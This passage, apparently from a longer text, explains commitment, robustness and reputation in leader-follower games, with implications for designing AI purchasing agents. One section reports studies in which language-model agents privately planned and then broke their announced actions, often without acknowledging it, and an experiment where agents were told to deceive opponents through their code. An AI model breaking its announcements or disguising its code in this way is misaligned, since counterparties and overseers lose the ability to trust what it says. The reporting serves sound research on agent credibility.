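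Bulinski and colleagues also bound the gap, the most the leader can lose at its optimum if the follower breaks a tie against it. They draw the leader's payoffs uniformly between −M and M and show that the probability of a mixed optimum with a gap of at most g is no more than a constant times g/M, where the constant depends only on the numbers of actions. Mixed optima with negligible gaps are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely. Bulinski and colleagues stress that this doesn't make a large gap likely, because the optimum may be pure. The bound also doesn't cover how often a follower picks the harmful response, and real payoffs are not random draws.

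### Guarding against near-best responses

A designer can guard against more than exact ties by requiring a response margin, which is the amount the follower loses by switching from the intended response to its next best action. In the purchasing game, the margin in favour of R is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It is 0 at p = 1/2 and 1 when the buyer commits to D.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build this into the definition of the best policy. They assume that the follower may choose any action that pays it more than its best payoff minus δ. The leader then picks the policy whose worst outcome over all those actions is highest. With δ = 0.2, the purchasing game splits into three ranges:

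- If p is at most 0.4, the supplier plays L, and the sum of payoffs is at most 2.
- If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, it may play either action, and the guaranteed sum is below 1.2.
- If p is at least 0.6, the margin is at least 0.2, the supplier plays R, and the sum is 3.

A designer who maximises the sum can choose any p from 0.6 to 1 and gives up nothing. A selfish buyer chooses 0.6 and gets 2.4 instead of 2.5.

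The words "more than" in the definition exclude actions exactly δ below the follower's best. If the follower might also choose such an action, p = 0.6 would fail, and the selfish buyer could again approach a limit but not reach it. Gan and colleagues prove that a best robust policy always exists with the strict inequality.

They also bound how much the leader loses by being robust. Let Δ be the largest margin by which the leader can make each follower action better than the alternatives, using a different policy for each. In the purchasing game, the follower gets 1 more from L than from R under U, and 1 more from R than from L under D, so Δ is 1. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the robust leader gets at least its strong Stackelberg payoff minus δ/Δ. The proof mixes the optimistic policy, with weight 1 − δ/Δ, with the policy that most favours the intended response,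 with weight δ/Δ. Here δ is 0.2, so the mix is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the selfish buyer's robust choice. The bound allows a loss of 0.6 on the buyer's payoff scale of 0 to 3, but the actual loss is 0.1.

This approach doesn't depend on why the follower falls short of its best, so one margin can cover carelessness, noisy observation of the policy and errors in the designer's estimates. For instance, if (D, R) is actually worth only 0.5 to the supplier, the supplier chooses R only if p is above two thirds. At two thirds, the designer calculates a margin of one third, so a δ of 0.2 would be too small.

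That example also shows the weakness of a fixed cutoff. At p = 0.6, the guarantee is 3 if the supplier tolerates only losses below 0.2, but it falls to 0.8 if the supplier tolerates slightly larger ones. Computation is another obstacle, because Gan and colleagues show that even closely approximating the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, and the running time of their exact method can double with each extra follower action. For several followers, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* replaces exact equilibria among them with approximate ones, partly because an exact equilibrium may not exist.

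### Modelling the noise

The main alternative is to estimate how likely each mistake is. Quantal response, a model by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, makes every action possible and costly mistakes rarer. In its usual form, the follower chooses action b with probability

e^(λu(p, b)) / Σ e^(λu(p, b′)),

where u(p, b) is its expected payoff from b and the sum runs over all its actions. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best response. With two actions only the margin matters: the supplier picks R with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2p − 1))).

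Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, point out that a quantal follower splits an exact tie evenly however large λ is. At p = 1/2 the expected sum is therefore 2, even if the supplier is almost perfectly rational. The tiny adjustment that breaks ties for a perfectly rational supplier also does little here. With λ = 5 and p = 0.51, the supplier chooses R only 52.5% of the time. To steer a quantal follower, the leader has to make the desired action better for the follower by a margin on the order of 1/λ.

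The table compares four policies against an exact supplier and a noisy one with λ = 5. A selfish buyer who knows λ = 5 does best at about p = 0.79.

| p | Response margin | Buyer's payoff, exact supplier | Buyer's payoff, noisy supplier | Sum, exact supplier | Sum, noisy supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.50 | 3 or 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.86 | 3 | 2.41 |
| 0.79 | 0.58 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 3 | 2.87 |
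| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 3 | 2.98 |

If the supplier turns out to be exact, the selfish buyer loses 0.29 by planning for noise and 0.1 by planning for δ = 0.2. A designer who maximises the sum loses nothing by taking either precaution.

If the supplier is erratic enough, however, with λ below about 1.1, it wastes the tooling so often that the buyer should commit to U instead of D, even to maximize the sum. Under the worst-case approach, the buyer should also switch to U once δ exceeds 1, because then no policy can rule out L, but U at least guarantees a sum of 2.

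### Evidence from security games

Most of the evidence comes from security games, in which a defender commits to guarding targets with certain probabilities and an attacker then chooses a target. Rahman and colleagues simulated a defender hiding decoys in a 16-machine computer network. The strong Stackelberg policy made five machines equally attractive to the attacker. In theory it was worth −76.92 to the defender, but against quantal attackers it yielded about −77.4. In a version with different vulnerability scores, nine machines tied and the shortfall grew to roughly 17 points.

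A policy designed for quantal attackers did better in all 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ. Rahman and colleagues then tested one such policy, unchanged, against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other rules. It beat the strong Stackelberg policy against 12 of them, including one that picked the near-best target most harmful to the defender. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the four that put extra weight on the single best target, so in that game the defender lost little by allowing for noise when the attacker was close to exact.

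Experiments with people have had mixed results. Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH, a worst-case method with no fixed cutoff, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. MATCH limits the defender's loss from any deviation by the attacker to β times the attacker's own loss from that deviation. Online participants saw the payoffs and guarding probabilities for eight gates and chose one to attack. With β set to 1, MATCH did significantly better than a quantal response design in 42 of 100 new payoff tables and significantly worse in 6. The quantal model's predictions failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the tables.

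Pita and colleagues then re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the tables where MATCH had already won. MATCH still won 8 and lost none, but choosing only from those tables meant the comparison was not neutral. The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that a value fitted to one game may not suit another.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result by modeling the noisy attacker as responding to a weighted sum of the guarding probability, the reward and the penalty instead of expected payoff. They learned the weights from earlier games. The new model fitted 51% of the 100 tables, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Policies based on it beat MATCH in 13 of 22 new tables and lost in one. Against a version of MATCH that used the same weighted sum and a tuned β, they won in only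 five and lost in three, so much of the advantage came from better knowledge of the attackers.

They also tested 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, using weights learned from online workers. The modelled policy did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 tables, and the difference was significant in 19. Its lead over MATCH shrank to 6 wins against 3. Under ordinary quantal response, the experts' λ was 0.91 and the workers' was 0.77, in games with payoffs between −10 and 10. At those values, if one target is worth one point more than another, an expert is about 2.5 times as likely to choose the better target as the other, and a worker about 2.2 times as likely.

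The evidence therefore supports allowing for mistakes more strongly than it supports either method of doing so. A behavioural model is better when the designer has data on similar people in similar games, and a worst-case margin is better otherwise. However, all of these games set a defender against an attacker. Where the two sides' interests overlap, as in the purchasing game, assuming the most harmful near-best response may be needlessly pessimistic. For example, with β = 1, MATCH applied to the sum of payoffs would choose U, because a mistake by the supplier at D reduces the total by 3 but the supplier's own payoff by only 1.

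### Choosing among policies that tie

In the purchasing game, every p from 1/2 to 1 is optimal in theory for a designer who maximises the sum of the payoffs. A sensible rule is to choose the policy with the largest response margin, which here is D. This loses no welfare if the supplier always chooses its best response, and D leads to R as long as the supplier's payoff from (D, R) is above 0.

The rule needs some tolerance, because exact ties in welfare are rare. If the buyer got 1.99 at (D, R), a designer who insisted on the maximum would pick p = 1/2, for a sum of 2.995 that depends on the follower breaking a tie favourably. A designer willing to accept 2.99 could choose D, with a margin of 1. How much welfare to give up for a larger margin depends on how reliable the follower is, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

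A large margin increases the follower's loss from a mistake, but it can also increase everyone else's. Suppose the supplier carelessly makes standard parts 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. The expected sum is then lower at D (2.70) than at p = 0.6 (2.78), because every slip at D wastes the tooling.

The margin is also only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the supplier's true payoff from making custom parts at (D, R) is −0.5, the supplier responds to D by making standard parts, and both players get 0. Committing to U would have given them 1 each.

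## Making the commitment visible and believed

A response margin protects the leader only if the follower knows the policy and expects the leader to carry it out. If the supplier suspects that the buyer will play U, it makes standard parts even when the buyer has chosen D, and the tooling goes to waste.

### Why saying D is not enough

U gives a selfish buyer 1 more than D whatever the supplier does, so a buyer that announces D still has no reason to follow through. The supplier also learns nothing from the announcement, because a buyer gains 2 from being believed whether it plans to play D or U, and so would announce D either way. Game theorists call such free, non-binding messages cheap talk.

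AI agents often treat their announcements this way. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play one-shot games in which every player had publicly announced an action. The models then chose privately, departing from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In most of these cases, they didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make these promises.

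A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed that limitation by having groups of five agents write a private plan, make their own announcements and then act, over ten rounds. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where agents broke the most announcements, they had already written the deviation into their private plans in over 90% of cases. Some broken announcements were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents announced expensive meals and then nearly always ordered cheap ones, which left all five better off than in equilibrium.

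The bigger problem for a designer appeared when Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds. A buyer's agent that sincerely announces "D" can't assume that a supplier's agent from another developer will take the announcement as sincere.

### What a follower can check

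*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A designer has roughly four ways to earn that belief.

The company can delegate the purchase to an agent that cannot play U, and give up its right to step in. Firms do something similar when they hire managers whose incentives differ from the owners'. The company can also publish the agent's policy or code. It can sign a contract to forfeit more than 1 if it plays U, which makes D its best action whatever the supplier does. This is the house buyer's bet from Schelling again, except that here the other side also gains. Finally, the agent can build a record of playing D.

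| Arrangement | What the supplier can check | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The agent's formal authority | That nobody will override or replace the agent |
| Published policy or code | What the policy does in each situation | That the running agent follows the published version |
| Contract with a penalty | The terms and the size of the penalty | That the enforcer will detect U and collect |
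| Record of behaviour | What the agent did before | That it will do the same next time |

Several technical proposals try to close the gap for published policies. In *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025), each agent signs a machine-readable statement of its policy and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, on a shared ledger. Others can then check that the statement hasn't been altered, but not that the agent obeys it. Hardware attestation goes further by having a secure processor produce a signed report of the software it is running. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents' messages to each other include such a report on their full software configuration. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to an action a short proof that it satisfies an agreed formal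 policy. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation.

If the policy sits inside a neural network, an attestation shows the supplier which network is running but not what it will do. The designer can get around this by writing D into ordinary code outside the network, so that the model negotiates dates and quantities but can't cancel the tooling. A proof that arrives with the buyer's action also comes too late for a supplier who has already had to choose what to make. It helps only if the supplier knows beforehand that the system blocks every order without a valid proof.

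### Whether other agents can read the policy

Published code can also respond to the other side's code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, no player can gain by submitting a different program. For example, a program might cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and a player who switches to a defecting program loses the other's cooperation.

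*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that these early constructions are brittle because they depend on an exact match, so renaming a variable is enough to end cooperation. A more flexible program looks for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalises such programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and caps the length of the proofs they look for. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers the approach hopeless in practice for arbitrary code written by an adversary. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament that gave programs each other's source code, in which the top three entries ignored that code and played at random.

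Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that randomise, which is another reason for a designer to prefer plain D to a mixture.

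None of those programs was written to fool its reader. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents when doing so was to their advantage, including through how their code looked. The opponents could inspect the code from the previous round, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform them. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one model to write the programs.

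In Glass, each player writes its policy in plain English instead of code, and a language model applies it to a game in which one player either splits a sum of money or keeps it all. With the payoffs in the main tournament, a player loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with another player, so writing a clear policy matters more than judging others well.

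The two policies that ignored the other player's text, "always share" and "always keep", finished last. This isn't evidence against plain D in the purchasing game, where D gives the supplier a reason to make custom parts. The recipient in Glass's game has no move of its own, so unconditional sharing can't improve its response.

### Building a record

If the supplier can't inspect the policy, the buyer can demonstrate it. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived leader who faces a new follower in every round. Each follower sees all of the leader's past actions and cares only about its own round. The followers assign some positive probability to the leader being a committed type that always plays the single action it would most like to commit to, which is D here. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a patient enough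 leader then gets almost its full commitment payoff, or more, in every Nash equilibrium, even if it is purely selfish.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the proof in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. It works by counting bad responses. Let h be the probability that a follower must assign to D before it responds well. In the purchasing game, h is 0.5.

1. Suppose the leader plays D in every round, for whatever reason.
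2. If a follower responds with L, it must have thought that D had a probability of at most h.
3. The leader then plays D anyway. By Bayes' rule, the followers divide their probability of the committed type by the probability they had given to D. It therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/h, which means that it at least doubles here.
4. In all other rounds this probability stays the same or rises, because the committed type always plays D.
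5. After T bad responses it is at least m/hᵀ. Since it can't exceed 1, T can't exceed ln(m)/ln(h).

With m = 0.01 and h = 0.5, the limit is 4.61/0.69, or about 6.6, so there are at most six bad responses. In the slowest case, the probability of the committed type doubles after each bad response, from 1% to 64% after six. The next supplier then thinks D is at least 64% likely and makes custom parts.

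Each bad response produces (D, L), with a total payoff of 0 instead of the 2 the players would get at (U, L), so six bad responses lose 12. Each good response produces (D, R), with a total payoff of 3, a gain of 1. Recovering the loss therefore takes 12 further rounds, and total welfare is ahead from the 19th round on. A selfish buyer breaks even after only six further rounds, since it loses 1 in each bad round and gains 1 in each good one.

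| Initial probability m | Most bad responses | Welfare lost | Further rounds to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 38 | 38 |

Even very sceptical suppliers are persuaded fairly quickly, because the limit grows with the logarithm of 1/m. The designer's patience matters more than the suppliers' scepticism. If the six bad rounds come first and play continues indefinitely, steady D raises total welfare only if the designer values each round at more than about 93.5% of the one before.

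The first six suppliers each get 0 instead of 1. Later suppliers get 1, the same as they would have had at (U, L), so the whole gain goes to the buyer. A designer who ranks outcomes by the lowest payoff would have to compensate the early suppliers.

Six is a worst case, and it arises only if suppliers expect an uncommitted buyer to imitate a committed one. If they think an uncommitted buyer always plays U, a single D convinces them completely. They must think an uncommitted buyer would play D almost half the time for their belief in the commitment to merely double in the first round.

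### When the agent really does play D

Levine and Fudenberg's leader may be selfish and only imitating the committed type. If the developer has actually programmed the agent to play D, the agent will keep playing it, and only the suppliers' beliefs are in doubt. The limit on bad responses then holds as long as suppliers start with some m above zero, update it correctly and respond to what they expect in the current round, even if no one is in equilibrium.

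Anything that raises m shortens the process, so the other arrangements work well alongside a record. If an audit of the agent's code raised m from 1% to 60%, suppliers would make custom parts from the first round.

The developer can still change the program, but random updates do fairly little damage. Suppose suppliers think that in each round there is a probability ρ that the developer has replaced the agent with a new one, which is committed to D with the original probability m. Wolitzky reports a result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson that, at any point in the relationship, the leader's expected payoff has the same lower bound as if the leader were starting out with a reputation of ρm. With ρ = 0.05 and m = 0.01, that reputation is 0.0005, for which the formula allows ten bad responses instead of six.

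Updates that the developer times for its own benefit are a more serious problem. A selfish developer could run D until a supplier has started on a batch of custom parts, switch to U for one profitable round, and then switch back. The supplier then has to judge the developer's incentives, and the agent's good record doesn't help much with that. One remedy is to delay each update until suppliers have had notice of it and a chance to change what they make. U earns more than honest D only if the supplier is still making custom parts, so advance notice removes the temptation. A policy that nobody can ever revise would be even more credible, but it would also lock in the designer's mistakes.

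### Followers who think ahead

The reputation theorem assumes that each follower cares only about the current round. A supplier who expects to deal with the buyer for years may hesitate longer. So far the supplier has made only standard parts and seen the buyer play D, so it can't tell from the record how the buyer will respond to custom ones. Wolitzky gives the example of a leader who plays the commitment action until the follower responds well, then punishes the follower from then on. A patient follower who suspects the leader of this has a reason to hold back, however long the record is.

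In the purchasing game, this fear justifies only limited caution. The supplier can guarantee itself 0.5 per round but earns nothing by making standard parts against D, so a patient supplier facing steady D would make custom parts at least about half the time. That is still a poor result, because alternating between standard and custom parts produces an average total of 1.5, less than the 2 at (U, L).

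Both sides can do badly even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas about a game in which two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Although each player has a small chance of being committed to that action, both get almost nothing in some equilibria.

Reputation works again if the follower sees the leader's actions with enough noise that every possible observation sometimes occurs, because the follower then learns how the leader reacts to each one. It also works if the leader might be a type that punishes bad responses. Publishing the agent's code is more direct, since the code shows what the agent will do after the supplier switches to custom parts.

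### Why reputations fade

In Levine and Fudenberg's model, followers see exactly what the leader did. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) studies followers who see only an unreliable public signal of the leader's actions. In its example, the leader has the same payoffs as the buyer in the purchasing game, and the follower gains or loses as much by switching actions as the supplier does, so the results carry over to that game.

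Suppose the signal reads "tooling paid for" 90% of the time after D and 10% of the time after U. If everyone knows that the buyer is selfish, a very patient buyer can get at most 1.875 per round in any equilibrium. If suppliers think there is even a small chance that the buyer is a committed type, a patient enough buyer can expect almost 2 per round, measured from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues prove that this effect is temporary, because suppliers eventually become certain that a selfish buyer is selfish.

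A long good record makes each new signal less important. Suppliers attribute one bad signal to error, so the buyer can occasionally play U with little harm to its reputation. But the lapses accumulate in the statistics and eventually reveal that the buyer is not committed. The theorem requires that any signal can follow any action, that signal frequencies identify the action in the long run, that the follower has a single best response to the commitment, and that the commitment and this response are not already an equilibrium of the one-round game.

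This result is consistent with the reputation theorem, which fixes m and considers ever more patient leaders, whereas Cripps and colleagues also fix the leader's patience and let the game run on. Their result doesn't apply to an agent that plays D every time, because it has no lapses to accumulate and suppliers' belief in it rises on average. The problem would return if a developer started allowing small exceptions because the agent's record was so good.

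For mixed commitments, reputations fade even when followers see every action, because one action is only a noisy sign of a probability.

### When wanting to look good does harm

A concern for reputation can also make the leader behave worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which this concern destroys all the gains from dealing with the leader. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the model with the example of a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The mechanic and the customer each get a payoff of 1 from the right repair, −2 from the wrong one, and 0 if the customer stays away. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic made before, but not whether they were right.

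The mechanic wants to do the right repair, but customers think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is a bad type who replaces every engine. If customers expect a good mechanic to be honest, each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers stay away once the probability passes two thirds, and eight replacements in a row raise it to 72%.

So after seven engine replacements in a row, the mechanic has a strong reason to do a tune-up even if the car needs an engine, because the bad type never does tune-ups and a single one proves the mechanic isn't that type. The eighth customer can foresee this and stays away, since a tune-up done regardless of need is worth −0.5 to the customer on average. This makes the seventh engine replacement as damaging as the eighth was, so the same reasoning applies to the seventh customer, and then to every earlier one. A very patient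 mechanic ends up with a payoff close to 0, when it could have earned 1 per customer if nobody had suspected it of being the bad type.

Ely and colleagues identify when this happens. Followers must be able to stay away, and every action that attracts them must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. Followers must also think it too unlikely that the leader is committed to good service. Letting customers find out whether the repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if the customers have long-run objectives too.

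An AI mechanic programmed to make the right repair would never do a needless tune-up. It could still lose its customers through bad luck, since there is a 1 in 256 chance that its first eight cars all need engines. An agent trained to maximise its ratings would be in the same position as the human mechanic.

### Noise in what the follower sees

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even in a single round, the leader loses the advantage of moving first if there is the slightest noise in what the follower observes. Suppose the supplier's report of the buyer's choice is wrong 1% of the time. If the supplier is certain that the buyer chose D, it will treat a report of U as an error and make custom parts anyway. A selfish buyer can then switch to U and get 3. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is therefore (U, L), however small the noise.

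van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formula for a game with the same incentives as the purchasing game. If the report is wrong with probability ε, the buyer plays D with probability 1 − ε. The supplier always makes custom parts after a report of D, and does so with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of U. With 1% noise, the buyer gets 1.99 on average, almost the full 2. With 10% noise it gets 1.875.

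Huck and Müller also tested the two predictions on students, with 20 pairs at each noise level and new partners in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the commitment action in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly went along with the commitment, so experience moved play towards the mixed equilibrium and away from Bagwell's prediction. The theory is less settled, since Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all allow the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage.

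Even a small cost of checking can undermine commitment as much as noise does. A supplier who is sure the buyer will play D has no reason to bear that cost, and a selfish buyer who knows that nobody checks will play U. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't see the leader's action. Commitment regains its value if players follow quantal response instead of being perfectly rational. The practical lesson is to make checking free and automatic.

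Both arguments rely on the selfish leader's gain from playing U unseen. A developer who maximises the sum of payoffs gains nothing this way, because U and D both give a total of 3 when the supplier makes custom parts. For that developer, (D, R) remains an equilibrium even with noise, but so does (U, L), so the supplier still needs evidence about the developer's aims or its program.

### Seeing only a few actions

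If the commitment is mixed, the follower may have to estimate it from past actions. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) assume that the follower sees N actions drawn from the leader's policy and responds as if their frequencies were the true probabilities. They prove that if the leader has two actions and its payoff drops suddenly when the follower changes its response, the optimal mixed commitment yields less than its theoretical value even as N goes to infinity.

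The selfish buyer's commitment to p = 1/2 shows why. With any odd number of observations, half the time the supplier sees a majority of U and makes standard parts. The buyer's average payoff is therefore 1.5 instead of 2.5, whether the supplier has seen 5 actions or 5,001.

The solution is to move the policy away from the boundary, by a distance that shrinks as N grows. The table gives the results for a supplier who has seen 25 actions.

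| Probability of D | Chance that the supplier makes custom parts | Selfish buyer's payoff | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 2.09 | 2.66 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 2.27 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Muthukumar and Sahai show that the loss from a well-chosen adjustment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They also find that a leader can gain very little by hiding its policy from a well-informed follower, so even a selfish leader has little reason to do so. Fixed actions avoid these problems because one observation of D is as good as 25 if the supplier knows that the buyer always does the same thing.

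### Committing to part of a policy

Companies often commit to a range of behaviour rather than a single action. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a fishing company whose rivals can see how many boats it sends out but not how much it plans to catch. The boats commit the company only to a maximum catch. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a published rule that limits what the agent may do without fixing what it will do.

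A limit can work as well as an exact promise if it rules out the right actions. Suppose the selfish buyer binds itself to pay for tooling on at least 60% of orders. It wants to pay as rarely as possible, so the supplier expects exactly 60% and makes custom parts. A promise to pay on at most 60% of orders would achieve nothing, because the buyer would then never pay.

*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) analyses the general case. The leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given list of sets, then picks an action from that set at the same time as the follower moves. If the sets divide the leader's actions into separate intervals, the leader does no worse than in its worst equilibrium without commitment, and no better than with full commitment.

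With other sets, limited commitment can be worse than none. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. Without commitment, the leader produces 5/11 of a unit and earns 0.124. Now suppose it must first commit to one of two options. The first is to produce between 1/8 and 1/3, and the second is to produce either at most 1/8 or more than 1/3. The second option includes 5/11, but if the leader takes it, the follower may expect the leader to produce only 1/8 and raise its own output. Given that output, 1/8 is the leader's best choice within the second option, so the follower's expectation is correct. To avoid this, the leader takes the first option, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081.

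In the duopoly studied in the 2022 version, Bizzotto and colleagues also find that total welfare and the buyers' gain are both highest when the leader can commit only in part. They find that giving the leader extra sets to choose from never hurts it, but splitting the existing sets into smaller ones may. A developer that wants its agent to make more precise promises should therefore add them while keeping the looser ones available.

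## Rewarding and punishing in repeated play

In the purchasing game, the buyer could reach the good outcome with a fixed action, because D made custom parts the supplier's best response. The prisoner's dilemma has no such action, because the follower defects whatever the leader has committed to. These are its most common payoffs (leader first):

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
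| Leader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Leader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the leader cooperates with probability p, the follower gets 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, an advantage that grows as the leader cooperates more often. With a fixed policy, the payoffs sum to at most 5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

If the two players meet repeatedly, the leader can use a conditional policy, in which its next action depends on what the follower did. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the follower's previous action. Defecting still gains the follower 2 in the current round, but the leader then defects in the next round.

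### How patient the follower must be

Whether this works depends on the discount factor γ, which is the value the follower puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Against tit-for-tat, all that matters to the follower is whether the leader is about to cooperate or defect, which leaves three plans to compare:

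- Always cooperate: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).
- Always defect: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternate, defecting first and then cooperating while the leader retaliates: 5 + 0 + 5γ² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − γ²).

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if γ is at least 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ to be at least 2/3. Full cooperation is therefore a best response once γ reaches 2/3. If γ is the chance of another round, this threshold corresponds to an average of three rounds.

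A harsher policy, the grim trigger, cooperates until the follower defects and then defects forever. This rules out alternating, so a γ of 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation, but a single careless defection ends it permanently. Under tit-for-tat, the same defection lowers the sum of payoffs from 6 to 5 for two rounds, and then cooperation resumes.

### Many equilibria, one leader

A leader's punishment can't force a player below its security level, the payoff that player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this level is 1, since either player can secure that much by defecting.

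According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and the pattern gives each of them more than its security level on average. Each player follows the pattern as long as the other does, and if one deviates, the other holds the deviator down to its security level.

This leaves many equilibria. Constant cooperation is one, with average payoffs of 3 and 3. In another, the follower always cooperates and the leader defects every other round, which gives the leader an average of 4 and the follower 1.5. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't predict which of these the players will reach, and two players who expect different patterns may punish each other.

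A committed leader can settle the matter by choosing the pattern and the punishment in advance. The follower then faces an ordinary decision problem, with the leader's behaviour as a fixed part of its environment. The leader can also choose from more patterns than the folk theorem allows. Only the follower's payoff has to exceed its security level, because the leader is bound to the pattern even if it would gain by deviating.

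A designer who maximises the sum of payoffs, or the lowest payoff, has both players cooperate in every round. A selfish leader would cooperate in just over a third of the rounds while the follower cooperated in all of them. The leader would then get almost 4.33 per round and the follower just over 1.

### Bully and Godfather

The folk theorem assumes a follower who understands the threat. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested whether simple learning programs would respond to threats. Their starting point was spectrum auctions, in which bidders are not allowed to talk to each other but can make threats through their bids.

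Bully and Godfather are two leader policies for repeated games. Bully always plays the fixed action that earns it the most when the follower best-responds, so it is a selfish leader restricted to pure strategies. Godfather first looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its action from the pair in the first round and after every round in which the follower played the other action in the pair. If the follower played anything else, Godfather holds it to its security level for the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

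The followers used Q-learning, which continually updates an estimate of the long-run payoff from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They chose at random 10% of the time and had a discount factor of 0.9. One version, Q0, had no memory, while the other, Q1, remembered its own previous action. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 rounds across 100 runs.

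In all three games below, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector and the cooperator get 2 and 0 in assurance, 5 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3.5 and 1.5 in chicken. The table shows the average payoff of the player named in the second column.

| Game | Player | Against Q0 (no memory) | Against Q1 (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
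| Assurance | Bully (always cooperates) | 2.850 | 2.850 |
| | Godfather | 1.387 | 2.805 |
| | A learner of the same kind | 1.431 | 1.662 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Bully (always defects) | 1.202 | 1.198 |
| | Godfather | 1.383 | 2.947 |
| | A learner of the same kind | 1.179 | 1.204 |
| Chicken | Bully (always defects) | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| | Godfather | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| | A learner of the same kind | 2.452 | 2.868 |

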